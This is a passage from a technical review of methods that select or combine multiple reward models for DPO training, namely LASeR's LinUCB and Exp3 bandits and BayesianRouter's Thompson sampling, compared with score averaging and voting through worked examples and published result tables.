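LinUCB, short for linear upper confidence bound, assumes that each model's expected bandit reward is a linear function of the context. It picks the reward model $k$ with the highest value of

$$c^\top \hat\theta_k + \alpha\sqrt{c^\top A_k^{-1} c}, \qquad \hat\theta_k = A_k^{-1} b_k$$

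The first term is the estimated bandit reward for prompts like these. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which is large when the algorithm has rarely tried the model on similar prompts, and $\alpha$ sets its size. After seeing the bandit reward $r$, LinUCB updates only the model it picked:

$$A_k \leftarrow A_k + cc^\top, \qquad b_k \leftarrow b_k + r\,c$$

The matrix $A_k$ thus records which kinds of prompt the model has labelled, and the vector $b_k$ records how well that went.

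To see how the bonus works, take a simplified case in which every maths batch has the same context vector, of length 1, with $\alpha = 1$ and $b_k$ starting at zero. Suppose LinUCB has picked model A eight times, with an average bandit reward of 0.6, and model B three times, with an average of 0.5. A's estimate is $4.8/9 = 0.53$ and its bonus is $1/\sqrt{9} = 0.33$, for a total of 0.87. B's estimate is $1.5/4 = 0.38$, but its bonus is $1/\sqrt{4} = 0.50$, for a total of 0.88, so LinUCB picks B again. If B's next reward is only 0.2, its total falls to 0.79 and LinUCB picks A for the next maths batch.

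The rescaling in step 5 compares each loss $L$ with the losses from all earlier batches:

$$r = \text{clip}\left(\frac{-L - q_{20}}{q_{80} - q_{20}},\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

Here $q_{20}$ and $q_{80}$ are the 20th and 80th percentiles of the earlier negative losses, and "clip" sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. If those percentiles correspond to losses of 0.70 and 0.50, a loss of 0.55 maps to 0.75 and any loss below 0.50 maps to 1.

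This scale doesn't account for when LinUCB picked a model. LASeR resets the DPO reference at the start of each iteration, so every pair starts with a margin of zero and a DPO loss of 0.69, whatever its label. Models that LinUCB picks later in an iteration may get a higher reward just because the policy has had more time to move. Nguyen and colleagues describe the bandit reward as the decrease in the loss, which would partly correct for this, but their formula uses the loss itself.

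Picking one reward model saves compute, but the label then contains all of that model's error. In the earlier example, a single model misranked a pair 36% of the time, and the average of four independent models did so 24% of the time. A bandit that picks among four equally good models still has a 36% error rate. The policy can average out some of these mistakes because it learns from many pairs. But picking improves the labels themselves only if the models differ in quality from prompt to prompt and a signal reveals the difference.

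### Exp3 for rewards that keep changing

LinUCB assumes that a reward model's usefulness for a given kind of prompt stays fixed. That is doubtful here, because the policy changes after every batch, which changes its loss. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also tested Exp3, an algorithm designed for adversarial settings, where rewards may change in any way.

Exp3 ignores the prompt. It keeps a running total $S_k$ for each of $K$ reward models and picks one at random with probability

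$$p_k = (1-\gamma)\frac{e^{S_k}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}} + \frac{\gamma}{K}$$

The last term gives every model a minimum chance of being chosen, so a model that did badly early on can recover. With four models and $\gamma = 0.1$, that minimum is 2.5%.

After each batch, Exp3 adds a multiple of $r/p_k$ to the chosen model's total. Dividing by $p_k$, the probability of picking that model, corrects for Exp3 picking some models more often than others. If Exp3 picks a model a tenth of the time, $r$ is multiplied by ten each time, so on average the model's total grows as if Exp3 had tried it on every batch.

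The standard algorithm multiplies this credit by a small step size, $\gamma/K$, which the formula in the LASeR paper omits. If four models start with equal probabilities and one receives a bandit reward of 0.5, its probability rises from 25% to about 26% with the step size, but to about 66% without it. Anyone reproducing the method would need to check which version the code uses.

On the reasoning tasks, Exp3 did about as well as LinUCB, even though it doesn't use the prompts to choose a reward model. Nguyen and colleagues trained on each reasoning dataset separately, so favouring one reward model per dataset may have been enough. Ignoring the prompts would reduce Exp3's performance more on a mixture of poetry and algebra.

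### BayesianRouter starts with labelled preferences

Both algorithms start with no information about which reward model is good at what, and learn this by trying models on batches during training. Wu and Lu (2026), in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, describe two further weaknesses of LASeR: prompts in one batch may need different reward models, and LinUCB can settle on a poor model too early. Their method, BayesianRouter, learns the models' strengths from labelled data beforehand, then picks a model for each preference pair by Thompson sampling.

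Thompson sampling chooses an option at random, in proportion to the chance that it is the best. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) sets out the simplest version, in which every trial succeeds or fails. The algorithm keeps a probability distribution over each option's success rate, draws one value from each distribution, picks the option with the highest draw and updates that option's distribution with the result. Suppose the algorithm started with no preference, and one option now has eight successes and four failures while another has one success and one failure. The second option has a lower observed success rate but still gets the higher draw about 30% of the time, because its true rate is so uncertain. As evidence accumulates, the distributions narrow and the algorithm explores less.

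In the first stage, Wu and Lu ran four reward models on 50,402 preference pairs with human labels and recorded which models got each pair right. A language model with 135 million parameters turns each prompt and its two responses into a list of features $h$. The router, the part that chooses a reward model, learns a vector $E_n$ for each reward model $n$ and gives the model an ability score of $h^\top E_n$ on that pair. It trains on pairs where one model was right and another wrong, using the Bradley-Terry loss with reward models in place of responses:

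$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(h^\top E_{\text{right}} - h^\top E_{\text{wrong}}\big)$$

A second output predicts separately whether each model will be right, so the router also learns from pairs on which all the models agree. Unlike LASeR's context vector, the router's features include the responses. That could help if, for example, a reward model is reliable on short answers but often wrong on long ones.

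The second stage runs during policy training. Each reward model has a weight vector $w_n$, and the router expects a bandit reward of $h^\top w_n$ for picking it. It doesn't know $w_n$ exactly, so it keeps a normal distribution with mean $\mu_n$ and covariance $\Sigma_n$. The vector $E_n$ from the first stage serves as the starting mean. For each pair, the router draws a weight vector for every model, picks the model with the highest $h^\top w_n$ and uses that model's label for DPO. It then updates the distribution of each model it used:

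$$\Sigma_n'^{-1} = \Sigma_n^{-1} + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i h_i h_i^\top, \qquad \mu_n' = \Sigma_n'\Big(\Sigma_n^{-1}\mu_n + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i r_i h_i\Big)$$

The sums run over the pairs that the model labelled in the batch, and $\sigma^2$ is the assumed noise in the bandit rewards.

Wu and Lu set the starting variance to 0.02 and the noise variance to 1, which gives the first stage a lot of influence. With a single feature fixed at 1 and a starting mean of 0.6, one bandit reward of 0 lowers the mean only to 0.59, and 50 such rewards lower it to 0.30. With a starting variance of 1, which they used for the version without labelled data, a single bandit reward of 0 would lower the mean to 0.30.

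They justify the transfer by arguing that both stages use linear functions of the same features. The scales may still differ, because ability scores can take any value while bandit rewards lie between 0 and 1. If a reward model starts with a score of 3, its score can only fall when the router picks it, since no reward exceeds 1. Models that the router hasn't picked keep their starting scores. This encourages exploration, but partly as an accident of the difference in scale.

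The bandit reward again comes from the DPO loss. The router subtracts each pair's loss from the batch average, then rescales the result by percentiles as LASeR does. If the average loss is 0.60, a pair with a loss of 0.45 gets +0.15 before rescaling. This removes differences between batches, but within a batch a reward model still gets a higher bandit reward for labelling easy pairs.

### What a low policy loss measures

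A bandit's algorithm affects how quickly it finds the reward model with the highest bandit reward, but its signal determines which model that is. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar point about bandits that choose which subject a language model should practise next. Earlier bandits of this kind favoured subjects in which the model was improving, but their signal did not measure whether the practice helped in other subjects.

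A low DPO loss means the policy easily separates the two responses in the direction of the label. A scaled margin of 1 gives a loss of 0.31, compared with 0.64 for a margin of 0.1. The loss is just as low when the policy has learned a wrong label well.

How low the loss can go depends on how predictable the labels are. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) shows that if the recorded label favours a response with probability $q$, DPO's best margin for that pair is $\log(q/(1-q))$, even when the true preference is different. Putting this margin back into the loss gives a minimum average of

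$$-q\log q - (1-q)\log(1-q)$$

Suppose one reward model scores quality correctly on average, but random score noise reverses 24% of its labels. The lowest loss the policy can reach on those labels is about 0.55. Another reward model always scores the longer response higher, so its labels are perfectly predictable and the policy's loss on them can approach zero. The loss can expose score noise, because noise makes labels harder to predict, but a bandit guided by the loss would favour the second model even though it is misspecified.

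The loss also depends on the reference policy. Yang, Zhang and colleagues prove in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) that a policy can lower its DPO loss while still preferring the worse response. Suppose the reference gives the better response a log-probability 3 lower than the worse one, and training narrows the gap to 1. With $\beta = 1$, the scaled margin is 2 and the loss is 0.13, yet the worse response is still 2.7 times as likely as the better one. Nguyen and colleagues interpret a low loss as a large gap between the policy's log-probabilities for the two responses, but that interpretation holds only if the reference had no strong preference between them.

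A reward model that repeats the policy's original ranking gets no advantage from the DPO loss at first, because every margin starts at zero. It can get one from the second term that LASeR adds to the loss on reasoning tasks, which is smaller when the winning response was already likely under the policy. If one response has an average log-probability of −0.3 per token and another −0.5, picking the first as the winner adds 0.2 less to the loss than picking the second, whichever answer is correct.

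Later in training, the DPO term can reward agreement among reward models too. The policy moves towards the labels it has seen, so reward models that have labelled many pairs, or that agree with those that have, tend to get lower losses, which lead the bandit to pick them again. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) found a related pattern when DPO trained on conflicting preferences. The margins grew for the majority's labels but stayed negative and fell further for the minority's. If three reward models favour long answers and a fourth favours accurate ones, the fourth may have the highest loss because it is the only one without the length bias.

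Nguyen and colleagues warn of one form of this problem. Language models tend to rate their own text more highly, so the bandit could choose a reward model merely because it is built on the same model as the policy. Their main policy, Llama-3-8B, was not closely related to any of the four reward models. But they repeated the experiments with a Mistral-7B policy, and one of the reward models, Zephyr, is a fine-tuned Mistral-7B.

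Researchers disagree about whether easy pairs are good for training. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selects the pairs with the smallest margins because they produce larger gradients and carry more information. A bandit that rewards low loss instead steers training toward pairs with larger margins.

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, prefer pairs with large margins, because random error is less likely to reverse a large margin. They combine the policy's margins with those of an external reward model. On UltraFeedback, the two correlated only weakly, and some pairs with a large positive margin under the policy had a strongly negative one under the reward model. They convert each margin to a probability before combining them. If the policy gives a label a 90% chance of being right and the reward model gives it 10%, the combined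 probability is 50%, and the pair gets low priority.

### The case for trusting the loss

Wu and Lu acknowledge that the loss might favour "easy" reward models that agree with a flawed policy, but they give two reasons to use it anyway. First, a poor reward model may have a low loss on the current responses, but Thompson sampling keeps exploring other models. Training on their labels changes the policy, and the poor model's loss then rises. Second, good reward models tend to give consistent labels, which are easier to learn than the contradictory labels of bad ones.

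Exploration helps only if the other reward models don't share the flaw. If most of the pool favours long answers, switching between models still pushes the policy towards longer answers. A simple length rule can be applied to any set of responses, so the loss from following it need not rise as the policy changes. Such a rule is more consistent than any human judge, so the argument from consistency is stronger for random errors than for systematic ones.

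Nguyen and colleagues argue more modestly that DPO usually starts from a policy that can already tell good responses from bad to some extent. When they compared Llama-3-8B's log-probabilities for the preferred and rejected responses in RewardBench, the differences clustered near zero but leaned towards the preferred response. Such a policy's agreement with a label would be weak evidence that the label is right.

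### Which reward models the bandits picked

LASeR's choices followed the reward models' strengths, although it had no access to the RewardBench leaderboard. On creative prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, Nguyen and colleagues found that it picked OLMo and Eurus about 20% more often than Qwen, which scores nearly 40 points lower on RewardBench's chat questions. On maths prompts, where Qwen leads the other two by 15 to 20 points, LASeR picked Qwen about half the time.

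After training on WildChat, the bandit picked a reward model for each RewardBench question. The chosen models identified the response preferred in the human labels more often than any one of the four did when used for every question. On GSM8K, Qwen and Zephyr had the highest average bandit rewards once the values settled, and these two had also produced the best policies when used alone.

This is evidence that the loss carried information about quality in that pool. However, the WildChat test was favourable because Nguyen and colleagues sorted the prompts so that every batch contained only one category, which made it easier for LinUCB to learn which reward model to choose for each. Neither they nor Wu and Lu added a reward model with a deliberate, easily learned bias, such as favouring longer responses. LASeR held up when its pool included automatic metrics that correlate poorly with human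 judgement, but such metrics aren't necessarily easy to learn.

A follow-up experiment suggests that the bandit may not need to keep tracking the loss. Nguyen and colleagues froze the bandit trained on WildChat and used it to pick reward models for a new policy on reasoning tasks. Average accuracy was 76.2%, compared with 76.3% when the bandit learned during training. Most of LASeR's benefit on these tasks may therefore come from a stable match between prompts and reward models, which a developer could also learn from labelled examples.

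Another experiment replaced the loss in the bandit reward with the correctness of the winning response minus that of the losing one, based on the known answers. Average accuracy fell to 73.9%, below the 75.0% from using the reward models in a fixed rotation. This signal may have been too coarse, whereas the loss gives a graded value every time. If a policy answers 70% of questions correctly and its responses are independent, both responses in a pair are right or both are wrong 58% of the time, and the bandit learns nothing from such pairs. The result also shows that a signal's accuracy alone is not enough to predict its effect on the final policy.

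In Wu and Lu's training runs, however, LinUCB often settled on one reward model after a few batches and stopped selecting the others. They suggest that it had too few observations of each model and that the contexts were too similar. Averaging over a batch would make the contexts more similar. If the 16 prompts are unrelated, their average varies only a quarter as much as a single prompt does, so LinUCB receives much the same context for every batch. Sorting prompts by category avoids this, which may explain why LASeR's choices varied so clearly on WildChat.

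Wu and Lu also measured directly how often each signal led to a correct label. The right labels for the policy's new responses are unknown during DPO training, so they replayed 2,939 human-labelled pairs from RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark. They kept only pairs that at least one of their four reward models ranked correctly, so a perfect router would score 100%.

| How the router picked a reward model | Correct labels |
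|---|---|
| At random | 84.48% |
| Thompson sampling with the policy loss | 85.68% |
| The same, with losses compared across three random models | 87.38% |
| The best single reward model every time | 87.65% |
| The same, with losses compared across all four models | 87.72% |
| Labelled preferences alone | 87.92% |
| Labelled preferences and the policy loss | 88.23% |

Using the policy loss alone was 1.2 percentage points more accurate than choosing at random, a difference of about 35 pairs, but less accurate than using the best reward model throughout. Using the labelled preferences from the first stage was much more accurate, and adding the policy loss to them corrected about nine more pairs. A developer with suitable labelled data would therefore get most of BayesianRouter's accuracy without any training signal, at least when the responses are fixed, as they were here. A real policy produces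 new kinds of response as it trains, which gives the second stage more to adapt to.

The loss was much more informative when Wu and Lu compared reward models on the same pair. The chosen model earns a bandit reward of 1 if its loss is no higher than the average across all four models, and 0 otherwise. This removes the advantage of labelling easy pairs. It also makes the reward a measure of agreement with the policy. A pair has only two possible labels, so when the models disagree, those whose label matches the direction in which the policy has moved have the lower loss.

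The test's result of 87.72% suggests that the policy had mostly moved in the right direction. The four reward models each ranked between 78% and 88% of the pairs correctly, so the policy was learning from labels that were usually right. If most models in a pool made the same mistake, the policy would move towards that mistake, and the test would favour the models that shared it. Comparing all the losses also requires every reward model to label every pair, so picking only one model no longer saves any labelling.

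## Results where averaging and training-signal methods meet

Label accuracy matters only if it leads to a better policy. Nguyen and colleagues came closest to comparing the methods directly. They trained the same two policies with a plain score average, with an average whose weights change during training, and with LASeR's bandit. Wu and Lu later compared LASeR with voting methods, using other reward models, but did not include the score average.

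### LASeR against a score average

Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B by iterative DPO, where an iteration is one round of new responses, labels and training. They used three sets of questions with known answers: GSM8K, MMLU and StrategyQA, which tests commonsense reasoning. Every method used the same four reward models and the same number of preference pairs per prompt. The table gives average accuracy across the three sets.

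| Method | Training signal | Iterations | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | None | – | 71.83% | 56.22% |
| Score average | None | 10 | 73.65% | 57.22% |
| Average with learned weights | Yes, unspecified | 10 | 74.05% | 58.03% |
| Choice by a trained classifier | None | 10 | 74.60% | 58.65% |
| Random choice for each batch | None | 25 | 74.74% | 58.32% |
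| Zephyr, the leaderboard's best, alone | None | 10 | 74.87% | 59.30% |
| Fixed rotation | None | 25 | 74.95% | 58.79% |
| Agreement selection | None | 10 | 75.41% | 59.09% |
| LASeR | Policy loss | 10 | 76.32% | 60.74% |

LASeR beat the score average by 2.67 points with Llama and 3.52 with Mistral, but the training signal probably doesn't explain all of that gain. Learned weights, which also follow a signal, beat the average by only 0.40 and 0.81 points, less than the 1.09 and 1.10 gained by random choice, which follows none. Agreement selection, which gives every reward model an equal vote and keeps the pairs with the most agreement, gained 1.76 and 1.87 points. That is about two-thirds of LASeR's gain with Llama and about half of it with Mistral.

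The small gain from learned weights came mostly from GSM8K, where they reached 72.0%, compared with 70.9% for the score average. On MMLU, learned weights did slightly worse, at 66.9% compared with 67.0% for the score average.

Nguyen and colleagues also trained both policies on WildChat prompts and had GPT-4o compare the responses, with a correction for length. LASeR's Llama policy won 72.69% of comparisons with the score-average policy and 67.88% with the policy trained on learned weights. The Mistral figures were 73.27% and 65.41%. Against policies trained on Zephyr alone, LASeR won only 56.34% with Llama and 58.72% with Mistral.

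Random choice did less well on open-ended prompts than on the reasoning tests. LASeR beat it 78.33% of the time with Llama and 70.61% of the time with Mistral. LASeR beat the score average less often than that with Llama but slightly more often with Mistral, so it isn't clear that random choice is better than averaging on these prompts.

### An average no better than its members

The score average seems to have had a problem that could be fixed without a training signal. When Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama on each reward model separately, the policies reached 71.62% with OLMo, 72.84% with Eurus, 74.87% with Zephyr and 75.13% with Qwen. These results average 73.62%, almost exactly what the score average achieved. Scoring every response with all four reward models therefore gave about the same accuracy as one would expect from picking one at random and using it throughout.

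The average looks even worse on WildChat. LASeR beat the score-average policy 72.69% of the time, compared with 66.72% for the policy trained on OLMo alone and less for the other three single-model policies. These figures suggest that the score-average policy did worse than all four single-model policies, though comparing policies through a common opponent is imprecise.

Ordinary scoring errors are an unlikely cause. If all members measure quality on the same scale, the standard deviation of the averaged error can't exceed that of the least accurate member, however strongly the errors are correlated. Mismatched scales can break this guarantee, and Nguyen and colleagues averaged raw scores. Each score was the log-probability that a reward model, itself a chat model, gave to the response. They explain that these scores need no normalisation because they serve only to rank responses. That holds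 when one model does the ranking, but the mean of four log-probabilities is

$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\log \pi_i(y \mid x) = \log\left(\prod_{i=1}^{4}\pi_i(y \mid x)\right)^{1/4}$$

which ranks responses by the geometric mean of their probabilities. A model whose probabilities differ widely between responses has the most influence on that ranking, whether or not it is accurate. If this model was OLMo, the average would have followed the least useful member of the pool, since training on OLMo's labels left Llama slightly worse than supervised fine-tuning alone.

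The log-probability of a whole response also falls with every token. At a mean of −0.5 per token, a 100-token response scores −50 and a 200-token response scores −100. This favours short responses under every method in the table, including LASeR, so it can't explain why the average ranks low.

Agreement selection and random choice both avoid the problem of scale. Random choice also works like a vote when the policy trains on enough batches. If three of the four reward models score clear answers above muddled ones, about three-quarters of the labels on such pairs will favour the clear answer, which is enough for DPO to learn the right order. Random choice may therefore have done better on the reasoning tests because votes work better than uncalibrated scores, so its advantage is little evidence against ensembles in general. None of the baselines tested this by standardising the scores before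 averaging them.

### Longer training and single runs

Random choice and fixed rotation also trained for longer, with 25 iterations against 10 for the other methods, because Nguyen and colleagues trained each method until its results on a development set levelled off. The policies generate new responses in each iteration, so these two trained on two and a half times as much fresh data. Part of random choice's 1.09-point gain may come from the extra training.

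Their tests on long documents avoid this difference because they left the policy unchanged and used the reward models only for best-of-n sampling. The scores measure overlap with reference answers or summaries.

| Method | Llama: one document | Llama: several documents | Llama: summaries | Mistral: one document | Mistral: several documents | Mistral: summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 34.83 | 35.19 | 31.57 | 27.44 | 25.38 | 27.19 |
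| Score average | 34.51 | 35.52 | 32.38 | 26.75 | 25.71 | 28.17 |
| Learned weights | 34.69 | 35.80 | 32.89 | 27.55 | 25.42 | 28.63 |
| Zephyr alone | 35.12 | 35.83 | 34.26 | 28.93 | 27.93 | 30.42 |
| LASeR | 37.47 | 36.94 | 34.13 | 29.14 | 27.80 | 30.08 |

Without the extra iterations, random choice lost its lead. The score average did better on four of the six tests, by less than a point each time. Learned weights beat the score average on five tests, and LASeR beat the score average on all six, by 1.4 to 3.0 points. On three of the six, however, using Zephyr alone worked better than LASeR or any other way of using the pool.

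Most of the main results come from single training runs, but Nguyen and colleagues repeated the Llama reasoning experiments with five random seeds for LASeR, agreement selection and Zephyr alone. The three methods averaged 76.4%, 75.3% and 74.8%, respectively. LASeR led agreement selection by 1.8 points on StrategyQA and 1.3 on GSM8K, several times the standard deviation between runs. On MMLU it led by 0.25 points, less than agreement selection's standard deviation of 0.44. LASeR's advantage over agreement selection therefore looks reliable on StrategyQA and GSM8K, at least with this pool of reward models.

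The score average, learned weights and random choice were each run once. If their results vary as much between runs as those of agreement selection did, the 0.40-point difference between learned and equal weights could easily be due to chance. Random choice's 1.09-point lead would be hard to explain by chance, but extra training could have caused it.

### Noise added to the scores

Nguyen and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the reward models' scores while training Llama on GSM8K. At a noise level of 0.3, accuracy fell by 0.55 points with LASeR, 0.26 with a version of LASeR that chose reward models using Exp3, and 1.6 with fixed rotation. Both bandit methods lost less accuracy than rotation, but the difference between them means little, because LASeR's results on GSM8K had a standard deviation of 0.27 between seeds even without added noise.

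This test did not include the score average, although averaging cancels independent noise better than it cancels other kinds of error. Suppose all four reward models would score one response 0.5 higher than another, but each score receives independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. A single model would rank the pair wrongly about 12% of the time, and the average of four about 1% of the time.

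LASeR uses one reward model at a time, so it can't cancel noise by averaging across models. At best, it could favour models that give responses widely separated scores, because noise reverses fewer of their rankings. That LASeR is more robust than rotation therefore doesn't suggest that it would beat a calibrated average in the same conditions.

The noise may also have been mild. If Nguyen and colleagues added it to the raw log-probabilities, it would reverse the order of a pair whose scores differed by 2 only about once in a million times, and the scores of whole responses can easily differ by much more. Rotation's loss of 1.6 points would then need another explanation, such as variation between runs.

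### Weak reward models and irrelevant metrics

The case for selecting among reward models is stronger when some of their scores are worthless. Nguyen and colleagues enlarged the pool from four reward models to as many as eight by adding weaker ones. LASeR's accuracy stayed near 85.9% on StrategyQA, 74.8% on GSM8K and 68.1% on MMLU, while the accuracy of agreement selection fell. Agreement selection counts every weak model's scores in full, whereas LASeR's bandit algorithm can stop choosing a weak model.

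A similar test used metrics from ROSCOE, a collection of automatic measures of step-by-step reasoning. Adding metrics that correlate poorly with human ratings lowered LASeR's GSM8K score by 0.13 points, the Exp3 version's by 0.4 and fixed rotation's by 2.15. When ROSCOE metrics replaced the reward models, Llama averaged 74.71% on the three reasoning tests with LASeR and 73.25% with random choice. Training on a single metric, informativeness, gave 74.37%, so one well-chosen metric provided most of LASeR's gain over random choice.

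Rotation is an easy opponent in such tests because it must use every bad metric in turn. An average would suffer less. Take four useful scorers whose errors have a standard deviation of 1, and a pair of responses that differ by 0.5 in quality. Then add four metrics that are pure noise of the same size. With independent errors, the misranking rates are as follows:

| Method | Pairs ranked wrongly |
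|---|---|
| Average of the four useful scorers | 24% |
| Average of all eight | 31% |
| A perfect selector that always picks one useful scorer | 36% |
| Rotation through all eight | 43% |

Even when half the scorers in the pool are worthless, the average beats a perfect selector because it still cancels errors among the useful ones. If the useful scorers' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the average of all eight would misrank about 35% of pairs and lose nearly all of its advantage. A selector that can find the useful scorers does better than the average when their errors are more correlated than this, when their quality varies from prompt to prompt, or when the bad metrics in the pool use a larger scale.

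With a poor training signal, LASeR can fail to improve much on averaging. The variant guided by known answers instead of the policy loss beat the score average by only 0.22 points. This variant scored 65.46% on MMLU, slightly below the model before any preference training.

LASeR's lead over rotation also varied with the policy's loss function. It was 1.7 points with DPO alone, 2.4 points when the policy learned to imitate the winning responses, and 0.4 points with KTO, a loss that learns from responses marked good or bad instead of from pairs. The score average was not tested with these other losses.

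### BayesianRouter and a second test of LASeR

Wu and Lu tested LASeR against their own method, BayesianRouter, which learns the strengths of four reward models from labelled preferences and then updates its estimates with the policy loss. They used small reward models from the RewardBench 2 leaderboard and a Llama-3 policy trained with supervised fine-tuning. The results in their October 2025 preprint match those in the final version, published at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026.

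The first three columns below give win rates against the starting model on three sets of chat prompts, as judged by GPT-4. The last two give accuracy.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | Chat-Arena-Hard | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice for each pair | 58.39% | 52.50% | 61.20% | 73.46% | 56.07% |
| LASeR | 60.50% | 51.25% | 62.40% | 74.00% | 56.35% |
| Majority vote | 60.75% | 53.75% | 63.40% | 74.22% | 56.71% |
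| Agreement weighting | 61.74% | 56.25% | 63.60% | 74.30% | 56.43% |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B alone | 61.86% | 56.25% | 64.80% | 74.22% | 57.03% |
| BayesianRouter, policy loss only | 60.99% | 53.75% | 63.20% | 74.37% | 56.64% |
| BayesianRouter, labelled data only | 61.61% | 57.50% | 64.40% | 74.68% | 56.85% |
| BayesianRouter, both | 63.23% | 58.75% | 66.20% | 75.66% | 57.39% |

Agreement weighting trains on the majority label but weights each pair by the share of reward models that agree with that label. A pair on which all four models agree gets full weight, and one with a three-to-one vote gets 75%. Wu and Lu adapted the method from the variance penalty of Coste and colleagues.

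LASeR scored below both voting methods on all five benchmarks. The differences from majority voting are small, about three questions out of 1,319 on GSM8K and two prompts out of 80 on MT-Bench. The consistent order is stronger evidence than any single gap, but weaker than five independent results would be, because one trained policy produced all three chat scores.

This reverses the finding of Nguyen and colleagues, whose LASeR policies beat a voting method. One likely reason is that Wu and Lu's training was shorter. They made a single pass over the prompts, which for GSM8K means about 470 batches, with one choice of reward model per batch. Nguyen and colleagues ran ten iterations, which gave the bandit more than 4,000 choices. LASeR starts with no information about its reward models, so a short run gives it little time to use what it learns. Each group also compared its own method with a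 rival's, and researchers usually tune their own more carefully.

The full BayesianRouter did best on every benchmark, beating the better of the two voting methods by between 0.7 points (MMLU) and 2.6 points (Chat-Arena-Hard). A method that uses a training signal can therefore beat equal votes, but this one also learned from labelled data.

The router did better with those labels alone than with the policy loss alone on all five benchmarks, by 0.2 to 3.8 points. Without labels, it did about as well as majority voting, ahead on two benchmarks, behind on two and tied on one. It is still useful because it saves computation, running one reward model per pair while majority voting runs all four, but these results give no sign that it resists errors better.

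Adding the policy loss to the labelled data then gained another 0.5 to 1.8 points. In the earlier replay of human-labelled pairs, the same addition corrected only about nine of 2,939 labels. The loss may be more useful when the policy generates its own responses and they drift from the labelled data. Wu and Lu don't report variation between runs for the main results, so the smaller gains could be partly due to chance.

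How the router combines the two sources also matters. Wu and Lu also tried converting the scores from labelled data and from the policy loss into probabilities and mixing them with a fixed weight. Even with the best of three weights, the mixture did worse than labelled data alone on every benchmark. Starting from the labelled estimates and revising them gradually worked better, perhaps because a few unreliable loss values can't outweigh those estimates early in training.

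### Labels, votes and the best single model

Nguyen and colleagues had found no such benefit from labelled data. Their classifier, trained on RewardBench to choose a reward model for each prompt, averaged 74.60%, slightly below choosing a model at random. It had about 2,400 training examples, a twentieth of what BayesianRouter had, and its only input was the prompt. It also learned to pick whichever reward model ranked the responses correctly with the largest score gap, whereas BayesianRouter's training data recorded only whether each model was right. With raw log-probabilities, picking the largest gap favours models with widely spread scores, so the scale problem that affected the average may also have affected the classifier.

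Labelled data also help most on prompts similar to those in the training set. On test pairs from HelpSteer3, a human preference dataset that supplied part of the router's training data, the labelled router's choices gave the correct label 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.2% for majority voting and 81.4% for the best single reward model. On RewardBench 2, which the router wasn't trained on, its advantage over the best single model nearly disappeared, and majority voting scored lower than both, at 85.6%.

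The reward models that LASeR chose, using a bandit guided by the policy loss, labeled 85.5% of the RewardBench 2 pairs correctly, only three pairs fewer than majority voting. Both methods did worse than using GRM-Llama3.2-3B throughout. In the main table, that single model also matched or beat majority voting on every benchmark. When reward models differ this much in accuracy, an equal vote is less accurate than the best model alone.

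Wu and Lu's study shows that a well-informed router can beat equal votes on ordinary reward-model output. They added no noise to the scores or labels, so the study doesn't show how either method would respond as rewards get noisier. They also didn't test a score average, although averaging the reward models that output scores would have required only a common scale.

### What the extra scoring costs

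On GSM8K, training with the average score from all the reward models took twice as long as training with LASeR, and fixed rotation took three times as long because of its extra iterations. Across the three reasoning datasets, LASeR averaged 5.9 hours per run on four 48 GB GPUs. The bandit added 1.27 seconds per batch, compared with 36.39 seconds for the policy's computation.

Four times as much scoring only doubled the total time because generating responses and training the policy on them also took time. If those steps took equally long with both methods, scoring with one model took about a third of LASeR's time. Averaging two good reward models would then take about a third longer than LASeR, rather than twice as long. Reward models that share one network, each with its own output head, would take even less time.

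A more complex bandit algorithm can cancel much of the time saved. NeuralUCB, which uses a small neural network to predict how useful each reward model will be, raised average accuracy from 76.3% to 76.8% but took 10.3 hours per run.

Wu and Lu timed the methods with a pool of eight reward models, the largest of which had 32 billion parameters. BayesianRouter was faster than majority voting and faster than using the slowest reward model alone. LASeR was slightly faster still because it reuses features the policy has already computed. All eight reward models stayed loaded on seven of the eight GPUs. Picking one model at a time therefore saves computation, but it saves GPU memory only if the unused models can be stored elsewhere.

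### Fixed and moving weights in newer work

Two studies from 2026 compare equal or fixed weights with alternatives in settings further from LASeR's. Only one uses a training signal.

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JudgePanel*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to judge pairs of responses by writing a discussion among several imaginary evaluators, followed by a verdict. Its training combined four rewards, for the correctness of the verdict, the quality of the discussion, the decision whether to hold one, and the format. Every five steps, the researchers compared each reward's average with a target and moved its weight:

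$$\tilde w = w(1+\alpha\delta), \qquad w \leftarrow 0.3\,w + 0.7\,\tilde w$$

Here $\delta$ is the target minus the current average, and $\alpha$ is 0.5 for rewards below target and 0.1 for those above it. Upper and lower limits keep any weight from dominating or vanishing. If the correctness reward averages 0.60 against a target of 0.95, its weight rises from 5 to about 5.6 in one update. If the format reward averages 1.00 against a target of 0.99, its weight barely changes. Training therefore shifts towards what the model has yet to learn, mostly by raising the weights of rewards below target.

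Moving weights beat fixed ones in all four comparisons. With GDPO, which standardises each reward before adding them, accuracy rose from 89.74% to 91.33% on RewardBench and from 84.98% to 87.54% on RM-Bench. With GRPO, a common algorithm that adds the rewards before standardising the total, accuracy rose from 87.45% to 89.98% on RewardBench and from 83.98% to 85.64% on RM-Bench.

These weights follow a training signal, but the four rewards measure different goals, and fixed rules calculate each reward using known correct verdicts. The weighting rule also works in the opposite direction to LASeR's, since it gives more weight to a reward that the policy is failing to earn. If it were applied to reward models that score the same goal, a faulty one that scored everything low would gain the most influence. The gains that Qian and colleagues report are good evidence for rebalancing trustworthy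 goals, but they can't be carried over to noisy scorers of a single goal.

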